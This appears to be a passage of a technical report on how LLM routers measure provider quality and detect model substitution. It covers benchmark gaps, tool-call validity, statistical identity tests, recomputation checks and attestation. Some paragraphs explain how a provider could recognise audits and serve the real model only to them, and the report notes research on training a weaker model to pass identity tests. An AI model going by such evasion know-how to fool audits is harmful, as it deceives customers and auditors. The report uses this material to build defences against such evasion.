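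The monitoring system in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) compares each new batch of answers with a baseline and adds up the evidence until it indicates a change, rather than waiting for a fixed window to fill. But frequent checks need a much stricter threshold. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints for over four months. At that rate, a threshold of two standard deviations could have produced more than 12,000 false alarms. The team required a result at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average, and still identified 37 suspected changes. A change in behaviour isn't necessarily a decline in quality, so a router would still need a benchmark to check whether the answers had become worse.

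### The September 2026 comparison

Moustafa, who runs an AI assistant on open-weight models, compared OpenRouter's scores for 32 providers of DeepSeek V4 Flash on 7 September 2026. DeepSeek's own endpoint scored 90% on GPQA and 81% on the airline benchmark, while DigitalOcean's scored 75% and 58%. Most of the others were within a few points of DeepSeek on GPQA and about 5 to 7 points behind it on the airline benchmark.

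Moustafa's claim that a 20-point gap on the airline benchmark can't be noise would be too confident after a single run of 45 tasks. The 23-point gap between DeepSeek and DigitalOcean would then be only about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference. After ten runs of 50 tasks, the gap would be about eight times the standard error. On GPQA, one full run is enough to rule out chance.

A provider's score on one benchmark or model is a poor guide to its score on another. Sail Research had one of the worst GPQA scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 71%, but an ordinary 75% on the airline tool-use tasks. A router that measured only tool use would have missed the low GPQA score. DigitalOcean did badly with DeepSeek V4 Flash but scored 90% on GPQA with GLM-5.3 Flash, ahead of that model's own developer. A router that ranked whole companies by quality would have wrongly penalised DigitalOcean on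 GLM-5.3 Flash.

Declared quantization predicted little about an endpoint's GPQA score. Scores for DeepSeek V4 Flash ranged from 71% to 89% among endpoints labelled as 4-bit and from 71% to 90% among those labelled as 8-bit. The 4-bit median was only about one point lower. Ten providers, including DeepSeek and DigitalOcean, declared no quantization. Among the endpoints that did declare it, a customer who excluded the 4-bit ones would have lost four good endpoints and kept two of the three with the lowest scores.

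The labels are uninformative partly because models tolerate low precision to different degrees. DeepSeek trained V4 Flash to work at 4 bits, whereas third parties quantized GLM-5.2 after its developer had released it at 8 bits. *Quantized endpoints charge less per token but more per answer* (collectgarbage, August 2026) tested both models on 30 hard maths problems, three times each. Two 4-bit endpoints of GLM-5.2 succeeded in 82 and 85 of the 90 attempts, compared with 88 for the developer's endpoint. One of the two listed output tokens at 32% less than the developer but cost 11% more per solved problem, and the other listed the same price as the developer but cost 40% more per solved problem.

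Nearly all of that 40% came from two answers that ran until they hit the limit of 65,536 tokens. All the runaway answers from GLM-5.2 came from the 4-bit endpoints, but there were too few to show that quantization caused them. Ordinary answers were about 6% longer on one of the endpoints, which is firmer evidence. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, answers from the two 4-bit endpoints were not clearly longer or shorter than those from the developer's endpoint.

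A few very bad endpoints can lower a pass mark, much as a messy launch can. In the September scores, four of the 32 providers of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored below 76% on GPQA. OpenRouter's guide doesn't define σ, so suppose it is the ordinary standard deviation between endpoints. With all 32 providers included, σ is about 5.3 points and a mark calculated from these scores would be 77%, but removing the four lowers σ to 1.6 points and raises the mark to 85%. The median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median, is much less sensitive to extreme scores. Scaled to be comparable with a standard deviation, it gives a mark of 84% even with all 32 included. Oliva reports that Auto Exacto used this measure when it launched.

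### Why endpoints score badly

A provider's low score may reflect failed requests rather than worse answers from the model. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes tests of several open-weight models across providers, for which OpenRouter paid the usage costs. According to The Decoder, two providers of GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA, while Mancer and AtlasCloud scored below 40%. Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times, then marked them wrong. Mancer and AtlasCloud were among the providers that returned empty or incomplete answers, and Mancer also refused requests because of rate limits.

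Whether to count such failures depends on how customers use the endpoint. Someone who connects to Mancer directly gets no answer when it refuses a request, but a router can send the request elsewhere. A designer should therefore record refusals, incomplete answers and wrong answers separately. Otherwise a provider that is merely short of capacity appears to run an inferior model, and a rule that already measures refusals penalises it twice.

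Other providers cut answers off below the length they advertised. The aggregator may have been at fault when Epoch AI tested gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort. Amazon Bedrock didn't get the correct setting from OpenRouter, so all three levels performed the same.

A few simple tests can catch faults that general benchmarks miss. Moustafa sent three small images to five providers of a Qwen model that accepts images. Four described them correctly, while DeepInfra read a K as an R and called a red square blue. Two providers of another model, MiniMax M3, reported success but answered as if there were no image. Every provider of that model, including its developer, got the colours wrong, so that fault was in the model.

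The choice of reference also affects the result. A developer's endpoint may include repairs that other providers lack, and the median of all providers hides faults that most of them share. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) instead compares endpoints with copies of the official weights that Artificial Analysis runs itself. It tests tool calls, scientific reasoning and recall from inputs of about 100,000 tokens. In November, 24 of 103 endpoints scored below the reference by a statistically significant margin. With a 2.5% false-alarm rate, the test would have flagged only two or three if all the endpoints had matched the reference, so most of the 24 shortfalls are probably real.

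Artificial Analysis found that noise in the previous version's long-input test could hide differences in the other tests. It therefore raised the repeats per question from 10 to 25, and the average margin of error fell from 4.7 points to 2.6. The new version also corrected two answer keys and the automatic grader, so the extra repeats may not explain the whole drop.

### Tool calls in live traffic

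Benchmarks can take weeks to reveal a fault that live traffic reveals in hours. OpenRouter has checked customers' tool calls since August 2025. It tests whether each call is valid JSON, a standard format for structured data, and names a tool that the customer supplied. It then compares the call's arguments with the tool's schema, which lists the required fields and their data types.

OpenRouter calculates its tool-call error rate by dividing the number of requests with at least one invalid tool call by the number of requests in which the model finished by calling tools. If the customer's own length limit cuts a call short, OpenRouter doesn't count that as an error. It also treats calls to tools with a missing or unreadable schema as valid.

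The large number of requests makes the measured error rate precise. With 10,000 requests and an error rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, so a rise to 2% would be clear. But the error rate depends on the customers as well as the provider. If every call has a 1% chance of failing, a provider's error rate is 1% when its customers need one call per request and 4.9% when they need five.

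To reduce this bias in its 2025 analysis, OpenRouter gave large customers less weight, compared providers within a single application and checked that the schemas were similarly complex, as Clark describes. The router's random choice of provider allows a further check. If it randomly splits similar requests from one customer between two providers, a difference in their error rates can't come from a difference in customers. This check would have to exclude all but the first request in conversations that stay with one provider for its cache, because the later requests aren't assigned at random.

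A call can also be valid but still wrong. In one airline task, a small Llama model tried to change a reservation number that the customer had never mentioned and added a passenger called John Doe. OpenRouter's three checks would have missed the mistake because the format was correct, but the benchmark caught it.

The error rate also leaves out tool calls that are never made. Moustafa found that providers sometimes put the call in the text of the reply, where the customer's software can't run it. OpenRouter records some of these cases but doesn't count them as invalid calls.

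Tests of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, show how misleading an error rate can be. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run the model on vLLM, free software that many providers use. Across about 4,000 requests, the model made 248 tool calls, of which 30 (12%) were invalid. Moonshot's own endpoint made 1,286 calls, all valid. After engineers repaired the faults, the vLLM version made 1,325 calls, of which 318 were invalid. Its error rate had doubled to 24%, but the number of valid calls had risen from 218 to 1,007.

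Moonshot's test for providers avoids this problem by also measuring whether the model calls a tool at the right times. As Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* explains, it sends 4,000 requests to a provider and compares the decisions with those of Moonshot's endpoint. Precision is the share of the provider's calls that Moonshot's endpoint also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the provider also made. The similarity score combines them:

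F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Even Moonshot's endpoint gives slightly different results when tested again, because the model's output is partly random. Repeated tests of one version of Kimi K2 gave an average F1 of 84%, so Moonshot accepts any score above 80%. The table gives some results for that version from November 2025. SGLang is another free program for running models.

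| Endpoint or software | F1 | Requests with tool calls | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | At least 80% | 1,365 | 100% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76% |
| SGLang | At least 80% | 1,269 | 73% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72% |
| Groq | 70% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 51% | 644 | 84% |

Groq's calls were all valid, but they often came at different times from Moonshot's. Together matched Moonshot's timing more closely, but some of its calls were invalid. A router that checked only validity or only timing would miss one of these problems.

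Moonshot competes with the providers it tests, and *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) promotes the company's own service alongside the results. But Moonshot has published the testing software and half of the test requests, so a provider can repeat much of the test. Moonshot keeps the other half private, which makes it harder for providers to tune their endpoints to the requests.

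A later version, introduced with Kimi K2.6 in Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, covers more kinds of failure. It first checks that the endpoint enforces the correct settings, then tests images, long mathematical reasoning, tool calls and programming. The long problems are meant to reveal faults in memory handling and quantization that short questions miss. A full evaluation took about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers. That is practical before a launch but too slow to repeat every few hours, so a router also needs the simpler checks on live traffic.

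### Fault or intent

OpenRouter attributes most of the differences to engineering faults rather than deliberate cuts in quality. Clark acknowledged that the company had occasionally seen quality fall as providers adjusted their software. Oliva blames parsers, the programs that turn a model's text into structured tool calls, and reports that quantization alone had no measurable effect on the quality of those calls.

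The repair of Kimi K2 supports this explanation. As a side effect of a security measure, vLLM had discarded a setting that marked where the model's reply should begin, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also turned empty messages into stray code in the prompt, and its parser rejected tool names in a slightly unusual format. None of these faults saved computing power, and Moonshot's engineers helped to fix them once they knew about them.

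In Moonshot's November test, 72% to 73% of calls from four hosted endpoints were valid, almost the same as with unmodified SGLang and slightly below vLLM. The simplest explanation is that these providers used standard software without the component that forces calls to match the schema. Moonshot had also traced many unexpectedly low benchmark scores to incorrect sampling settings.

Software faults would also explain why providers differ most just after a model's launch. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, noted that maths scores for gpt-oss-120b varied widely between providers shortly after its release. Clark reports that most providers had similar scores by September. Epoch AI likewise found that providers served the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3.

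However, providers have a financial incentive to reduce quality. collectgarbage reports that in June 2026 one provider, Umans, tried a 4-bit version of GLM-5.2, which cut the memory needed for each copy from 744 gigabytes to about 420. Umans soon withdrew it after complaints that the model's reasoning collapsed, and now serves models only at the precision their developers trained them for. A provider with less attentive customers could have kept the saving. Artificial Analysis also says that providers sacrifice accuracy to reduce cost and increase speed, and that bugs are another cause of lower accuracy.

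The operator of Glama, a competing AI gateway, wrote in a Hacker News discussion, *Kimi vendor verifier*, that it had removed all third-party providers because some were "obviously lying about their quantization". The comment gave no evidence, and benchmark scores alone couldn't have provided any, because they depend little on declared precision.

Accidental faults can also be hard to tell from deliberate ones because a provider has less reason to look for faults that save it money. For example, a provider will probably notice an accidental memory leak before an accidental limit on reasoning, because the leak raises its costs and the limit lowers them. A router could test for this by recording each fault it finds, whether the fault made answers cheaper to produce, and how long the provider took to fix it after a warning. If faults that save money consistently last longer, engineering difficulty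 is a less convincing explanation for the delay.

Other evidence can help distinguish faults from deliberate quality cuts in individual cases. If unmodified software reproduces a low score, or every provider that installed the same update declines on the same day, a shared fault is likely. DigitalOcean's good results with GLM-5.3 Flash suggest that its trouble with DeepSeek V4 Flash was specific to that model rather than the result of a general policy of cutting quality. There is more reason to suspect intent if an endpoint gets worse at the same time as its price falls, or does better on recognisable test questions than on equally difficult ordinary ones. Proving intent would usually require the provider's own records, such as a message approving a cheaper version that staff knew to be worse than the one on sale.

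A router doesn't need such proof before it moves traffic, because the customer gets a bad answer either way. But it should send the provider the failed requests, with customers' private data removed, and retest the endpoint after an agreed period. OpenRouter planned something similar in 2025. It would share results privately, remove providers outside an acceptable range and restore them once they had fixed the problem. Dating the warning also makes later failures easier to judge, because a provider that still sells the same faulty endpoint a month after receiving the evidence can't claim it didn't know.

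## Test whether a provider serves the model it sells

A router that measures only general accuracy could miss a complete change of model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested an endpoint sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and found that its answers most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark that OpenRouter uses as a health check, the real GPT-4o-mini scored 44.6% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 42.9%. The gap was wider on competition maths, where GPT-4o-mini scored 14.4% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.3%.

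Model substitution is when a provider advertises and bills for one model but serves a different or cheaper version. The provider can replace the model outright or serve a quantized copy under the full-precision name. It can also send only some requests to the substitute, or use the advertised model only for requests that look like tests.

Let P be the distribution of answers from the advertised model and R the distribution from the substitute. A provider that mixes the two gives its customers answers from

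Q = (1 − ε)P + εR,

where ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute. Outright replacement means ε = 1. At ε = 0.1, nine answers in ten are genuine, so an auditor needs many more of them to find the problem. A provider that treats tests specially sets ε to zero whenever it recognises one.

The auditor also needs a reference. For an open-weight model, this can be a copy of the published weights running on the auditor's own machines. For a closed model, it is the developer's own endpoint, so a router can compare a reseller's GPT-5 with OpenAI's but has no independent reference for testing OpenAI itself.

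### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem of testing whether a set of answers from the reference and a set from the endpoint could have come from the same model.

Their prompts were 25 random snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. They collected an average of ten continuations per prompt from each side. They then compared continuations of the same prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which the tokens matched:

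distance = (average match within the reference) + (average match within the endpoint) − 2 × (average match between the two).

Suppose two continuations from the reference match in 20 positions on average, two from the endpoint also match in 20, and a continuation from the reference matches one from the endpoint in 17. The distance is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. If both sets came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

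The auditor can estimate how large a distance chance alone can produce by pooling all the answers, dividing them at random into two new sets and recalculating the distance, hundreds of times. An endpoint fails if its real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. An endpoint that serves the advertised model therefore has a 5% chance of failing.

Gao and colleagues tried this on five Llama and Mistral models that they had quantized or watermarked (subtly altered so that the output is traceable). With ten answers per prompt, the test's median power (its chance of detecting a real difference) was 77.4%. It was easier to detect when one of 13 models had been replaced with another. The test caught all of these swaps except some within the Llama family, where its power fell to about 75%.

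In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints from nine providers of Llama models failed the test, which cost less than $1 per audit. Chance would explain only one or two of those failures. The output of some endpoints differed more from that of Meta's weights than the output of an entirely different model would have.

But a large distance doesn't always mean worse answers. In a later test of a Mistral model on Hugging Face, this method flagged the endpoint in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. Once the auditors restored the space, the rate fell to 21%. The method also flagged unmodified copies of two models in about 14% of trials when they ran on a different graphics chip from the reference, with the significance level still at 5%.

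### Ranking each answer against the reference

Those later results come from Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. Their own test uses more information from the reference model and sends each prompt to the provider only once. It works as follows:

1. Take 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.
2. Get one answer to each prompt from the endpoint and 100 from the reference.
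3. Score every answer by how unusual its words are. At each position the reference model orders all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the chosen tokens' ranks.
4. Find the percentile of the endpoint's score among the 100 reference scores for the same prompt.
5. Check whether the 100 percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint runs the same model, about ten of its answers should fall in each tenth of the range. If 25 fall in the top tenth, the endpoint is producing words to which the reference model assigns low probability.

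Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that sent between 0% and 100% of their requests to a 4-bit copy of the model. Averaged over that range, the test caught the substitution 64% of the time for Llama 3.2 3B, 59% for Mistral 7B and 39% for Gemma 2 9B. Also with 100 calls to the provider, the method of Gao and colleagues caught it 63%, 50% and 21% of the time. Hidden instructions that made a model ignore its safety training were easier to detect, at 86% to 90% on average.

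Neither method reliably caught 8-bit copies. The rank-based test flagged them 5% of the time for Mistral and Gemma, which is no better than chance, and 13% for Llama. An 8-bit copy may be nearly as good as the original. Its weights need half the memory of a 16-bit model's, so a provider could serve it to save memory with little risk of failing the rank-based test.

On live endpoints, the test flagged Llama 3.2 3B at the providers Nebius and Novita in more than 95% of trials. It flagged Gemma at Nebius in only 31%, so a result for one model doesn't carry over to the provider's other models. The test's main limitation is that the auditor must run the reference model and see its token probabilities, so it can't be used on closed models.

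Some providers return token probabilities, which carry more information than text alone. Suppose the reference gives "Paris" a 62% chance of coming next and the endpoint gives it 55%. An auditor who saw only the chosen words would need about 500 answers to detect the difference reliably, but a few reported probabilities might be enough. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, which described the hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints, uses the average log-probability of a single token. But many providers don't return these numbers, and those that do could falsify them, so the method is better at detecting faults and unannounced changes than fraud.

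### How many queries an audit needs

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents an audit called IRIS, which calculates how many queries to send before it contacts the suspect endpoint. The queries request random strings, such as eight random digits. Language models are poor at randomness, and each is biased in its own way. For example, one might overuse the digit 7, while another seldom repeats a digit.

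The auditor first collects strings from the reference and from likely substitutes, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. An answer that looks sufficiently unlike the reference's is called a tell. Let q be the share of the substitute's answers that are tells. Each query then has at least an εq chance of producing one, so the chance that m queries produce none is at most (1 − εq)^m, which is no more than e^(−εqm). Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable chance of a miss, gives

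m = ln(1/δ)/(εq).

If the auditor accepts a 5% chance of missing the substitution, the numerator is ln(1/0.05), or about 3. If the provider diverts 10% of its traffic and 30% of the substitute's answers reveal the substitution, the auditor needs 3/(0.1 × 0.3), or about 100 queries. If only 3% of the answers reveal it, the auditor needs about 1,000. A substitute that closely resembles the advertised model therefore takes many more queries to detect, even at the same share of traffic.

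The formula assumes that a single tell is enough to flag an endpoint, but honest endpoints produce tells too. If 1% of their answers were tells, an audit of 100 queries would flag 63% of honest endpoints. To keep false alarms to 5%, the share of honest answers that are tells can be at most 0.05/100, or one in 2,000, for 100 queries and one in 20,000 for 1,000 queries. The auditor can lower this share by defining tells more strictly, but that also lowers q and so raises the number of queries needed.

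The auditor needs many reference answers to show that the honest rate is low enough. If n reference answers contain no tells, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. The 100-query audit therefore needs about 6,000 reference answers with no tells, and the 1,000-query audit needs about 60,000. Zhang, Zhang and Qin calculate that 3,000 reference answers can support an audit of at most 50 queries, and 10,000 can support at most 166.

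If honest tells are more common, the auditor has to count tells and compare the rate with the reference's. Suppose 5% of honest answers and 30% of the substitute's are tells. Diverting 10% of the traffic to the substitute then raises the overall rate from 5% to 7.5%. Detecting that with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss takes about 1,000 queries, ten times as many as the formula gives. If the provider diverts 5% instead, it takes about 3,700 queries, nearly four times as many, whereas under the single-tell rule halving the diverted share only doubles the number needed.

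The main experiment used this counting method. Zhang, Zhang and Qin collected answers from 17 models through OpenRouter, mixed them to imitate a dishonest provider, and ran audits of 80 queries each.

| Share of requests diverted | Audits that detected it |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

On average, the audit flagged 1.7% of honest streams, but the false-alarm rate was above 5% for 8% of the model pairs and reached 56% in the worst case. A stricter test cut the average to 0.65% but lowered detection at a 30% share from 85% to 78%. These figures leave out 54 of the 272 possible pairs, mostly because the two models were close relatives or the advertised model's behaviour wasn't distinctive enough. If a provider saves money by substituting a smaller model from the same family, that pair may well be among those left out.

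IRIS can also estimate how much traffic the provider diverts. If 2% of the reference's answers, 50% of the substitute's and 14% of the endpoint's are tells, the estimate is (14 − 2)/(50 − 2), or 25%. An auditor who doesn't know the substitute can calculate only a minimum.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared one open-weight model across real providers, and IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of endpoints. They attribute this to quantization and differences in software. A router that penalised every detectable difference would therefore have hardly any providers left to buy from. It makes more sense to treat a failed identity test as a reason to run a quality benchmark and ask the provider what it has changed.

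### Evidence from resellers and gateways

The strongest signs of substitution come from unofficial resellers. They sell access to closed models below the official price or in countries where the developers don't offer it, without disclosing where they send requests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found 17 of them by searching the code behind academic papers, and counted 187 papers that had used them. Fifteen of the 17 were run by individuals who disclosed no verifiable identity, and four have since closed.

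Between September and December 2025, the team tested 24 endpoints from three of these resellers. It used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of prompts to an endpoint and finds the known model whose answers are closest to the endpoint's. Eleven endpoints, or 46%, matched a different model from the one advertised. In a controlled trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints and missed 5% of substitutes, so its errors alone are unlikely to explain the result.

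Cost-cutting explains only some of the 11 mismatches. Six of the served models matched a much smaller model or one that doesn't reason before answering. One of these six was sold as GPT-4o-mini, and the reseller charged 9% more for it than OpenAI. But four matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, and one matched an earlier version of the advertised model.

LLMmap's matches aren't always believable either. It identified two endpoints sold as GPT-5 as GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with only nine billion parameters. Yet these endpoints scored just 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on competition maths, far better than such a small model should do. LLMmap picks the nearest model in its library, so the result may mean only that the endpoints didn't behave like OpenAI's.

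A correct match can be misleading too. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity check at all three resellers, but it scored only about 37% on medical exam questions there, compared with 84% at Google. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced. The three scores were nearly identical, so the resellers could also have been buying from the same faulty source.

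Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten unnamed commercial gateways, which this report calls aggregators, in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*. They trained a classifier on features such as the number of reasoning steps and the answer's format and correctness. On official endpoints, where they knew the true model, the classifier's F1 score averaged 0.968 across 24 models.

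The researchers then sent each gateway 55 prompts for every model, repeating each prompt five times. The classifier recognised 97% of answers from OpenAI's own endpoint as GPT-5. Among the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the figure ranged from 13% to 97%, and at three it was below 50%. For GPT-4o it ranged from 47% to 95%.

These percentages don't measure how many answers were genuine. A gateway could alter the features the classifier uses by adding its own instructions to every prompt or changing the default reasoning effort. The test also can't establish whether the gateway or one of its suppliers made the change. Lin and colleagues therefore describe their results as signs of possible substitution.

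They also checked whether providers save money by dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, which leaves the model itself unchanged. In 25-turn conversations with GPT-4o, they gave the model an identity and a user's preference, then asked for both near the end. OpenAI's endpoint passed the check at turn 24 in all five conversations, while one gateway passed in only one. The gateway might have used a weaker model or cut the history. An identity test with short prompts would not detect cut history.

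The evidence against ordinary hosts of open-weight models is weaker. Gao et al., Zhu et al., and Zhang, Zhang and Qin found endpoints that differed from the reference or from each other, but none showed that a host had replaced the whole model. Quantization and the software faults behind the benchmark gaps between hosts could explain these differences. A router that buys from known companies should therefore expect altered copies of the right model more often than a different model, and choose tests that can detect such alterations.

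### When a provider recognises the audit

A provider could serve the advertised model to auditors and a cheaper one to customers, much as website owners used cloaking to show search engines a different page from the one visitors saw. None of the field studies tested for this, so it is still a forecast, but most audits would be easy to recognise. Benchmark questions are public, few customers ask for random digits 80 times, and Gao and colleagues' method sends the same prompts repeatedly. Zhang, Zhang and Qin also cite research showing that a developer can train a weaker model to pass identity tests.

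Suppose a provider diverts 20% of its traffic to a substitute model, and 30% of the substitute's answers are tells. By the query formula, about 50 queries are enough if the provider can't recognise audits. If it recognises 90% of the audit queries and answers those with the model it sells, only 2% of all audit queries reach the substitute, and the auditor needs about 500. With the counting method, the same change would raise the number of queries needed roughly a hundredfold. If the provider recognises every audit query, no number of queries will reveal the substitution.

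Audit prompts drawn from ordinary traffic are harder for a provider to detect because no shared feature sets them apart from customers' requests. The rank-based test was designed to blend in this way, and it sends each WildChat prompt to the provider only once. Zhu and colleagues haven't tested it against a provider that knows exactly how it works, and a provider could look up the prompts because WildChat is public.

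A router can do better because it already handles real requests. With customers' permission, it can remove private details from some of these requests and resend them later as audits, through the same channels, at the usual times and in the usual proportions. A provider that tried to serve the proper model only to audits would then have to serve it to many customers too, which would reduce its savings. The router should choose the requests at random, since a provider could recognise the audits from a fixed schedule alone.

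### Recomputing part of the work

The router can also check answers it has already delivered instead of sending separate audit requests. A provider then can't recognise an audit, as long as it can't know which answers the router will check.

Such a check has to account for randomness in how models write. At each step, the model gives every possible token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines all of the noise. An auditor who has the weights, the settings and the seed can run the model over a finished answer and work out which token should have come at each step.

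An auditor can't expect a provider's output to match its own exactly, because rounding errors vary with the chip and with how busy it is. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which a Qwen model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs with the random noise switched off. Their method, Token-DiFR, therefore measures how far the total for each of the provider's tokens falls below the total for the auditor's first choice. If the auditor's calculation gives "cat" a total of 5.2 and "dog" 5.1, rounding probably explains an answer with "dog". If "dog" has a total of 2, something is wrong. The auditor caps very large gaps and averages the results over many tokens.

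In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and the method separated 4-bit copies from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler shortcut, storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits. The rank-based test, by contrast, uses up to 3,000 tokens from the provider (100 answers of up to 30 tokens) and often misses 4-bit copies.

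Checking an answer takes less computing power than generating it, because the auditor already has the whole answer and can process its tokens in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the difference at three to five times, so rechecking a random 1% of answers would take roughly 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing power used to generate them all.

The provider has to use a known seed, but vLLM, which many hosts run, already accepts one as a standard setting. A router could attach a seed to every request so that the auditor could later check any answer. If a provider won't cooperate, the auditor can send requests with the randomness set to zero, which already works with any host of an open-weight model.

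Someone still has to decide which differences are acceptable. For one Qwen model, Hugging Face's software differed from vLLM about as much as the 8-bit memory did, though both ran the right weights. Karvonen and colleagues suggest calibrating the test on several legitimate combinations of chips and software, which reduces false alarms but makes small changes harder to detect. With such a mixed reference, the basic version of the test failed to detect that one Qwen model's randomness setting was slightly too high.

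Providers can make checking faster by sending some of the model's internal numbers with the answer. A second method, Activation-DiFR, compresses these numbers into a short fingerprint, which the auditor compares with its own fingerprint. It needed two tokens to detect 4-bit copies. The provider has to modify its software, and fingerprints of this kind typically add 5 to 20 bytes per token.

A fingerprint shows that the advertised model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could generate the answer some other way and then run the advertised model over it to produce a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would use as much computing as the provider had hoped to save. Their argument is only partly convincing, because by their own estimate processing finished text is several times faster than generating it. Token-DiFR doesn't have this weakness,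 because the tokens themselves have to match.

### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. When it starts, the chip calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and the model's weights and signs it with a key from the manufacturer, which produces an attestation. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects.

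This hardware check could also work for closed models, because the developer can publish the fingerprint without publishing the weights. The provider has to install suitable chips, accept some loss of speed and let outsiders inspect its software, since a fingerprint of unknown code proves little. Customers still have to trust the chip's maker and hope that nobody has found a way to break into the protected area. They also need a secure connection that ends inside that area, or the provider could show them a genuine certificate from one machine and answer from another. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they write that such hardware would eliminate doubts about where an answer came from.

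Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It then generates a proof that those weights produced the answer, and anyone can check the proof. Faking a proof is practically impossible if the cryptography is sound.

Generating these proofs is still far too slow for everyday use. One system that Karvonen and colleagues describe takes about 2,646 seconds, or 44 minutes, to prove a single token from Llama 2 7B. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take 15 days. Another takes 803 seconds for each step of the larger Llama 2 13B, so 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. These systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be faster, but they would have to be many thousands of times faster to keep up with a customer waiting for an answer.

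Even a valid proof covers only the calculation it describes. It shows that the committed weights produced the answer, but the customer needs the developer to confirm that those are the weights of the advertised model. The proof also has to include the full prompt the customer sent. Otherwise, a provider could shorten the conversation and give a valid proof that the right model answered what was left.

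## Check what selection pressure does to the models themselves

Tests for model substitution compare the served model with the developer's own version, so they can't show whether the developer has trained that version to win selection in ways that worsen qualities no router measures.

### When only some qualities earn a reward

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard economic model of this problem. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and clear writing. In the model both can happen, because a reward affects how much effort people make and how they divide it.

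Suppose a developer spends 100 days of engineering on each release, split between benchmark accuracy and calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Let the value to users be the square root of the product of the days spent on each. An even split gives √(50 × 50), or 50. Now suppose a router starts to reward only the benchmark score, and the team works 120 days but spends 110 of them on the benchmark. The value falls to √(110 × 10), or about 33.

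Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive how strong the reward for the measured quality should be. If the measurement contains no random error, the best reward per unit of measured effort is

B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ is the value of one more unit of measured effort, B₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured effort, and d is the amount of unmeasured effort that each extra unit of measured effort displaces. If B₁ is 1, B₂ is 1.5 and d is 0.5, the best reward is 0.25, a quarter of what the measured effort is worth. If d is 1, the result is negative, so no reward at all is better than a positive one. But the two kinds of effort can also support each other. Practice on hard maths problems might make a model more careful elsewhere, for example. If d is −0.5, the best reward rises to 1.75.

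A designer can rarely measure d, but can at least ask whether the work each selection signal encourages helps or displaces the work it does not measure.

In one version of the paper's model, an essential quality can't be measured and the worker will do a reasonable job without a bonus, so the best contract pays a fixed wage. A router can't copy this, because a developer it never picks earns nothing from it. However, developers also resemble the independent contractors in the paper, who own the asset they work with and so have a reason to look after it. A developer's asset is its reputation, which protects unrewarded qualities only if customers eventually notice when those qualities decline.

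### Selection without any intention

In the multitask model, somebody decides where to put the effort. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) removed that decision in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 agents the same five-digit arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. No agent knew the payment rule or learned how well it had performed.

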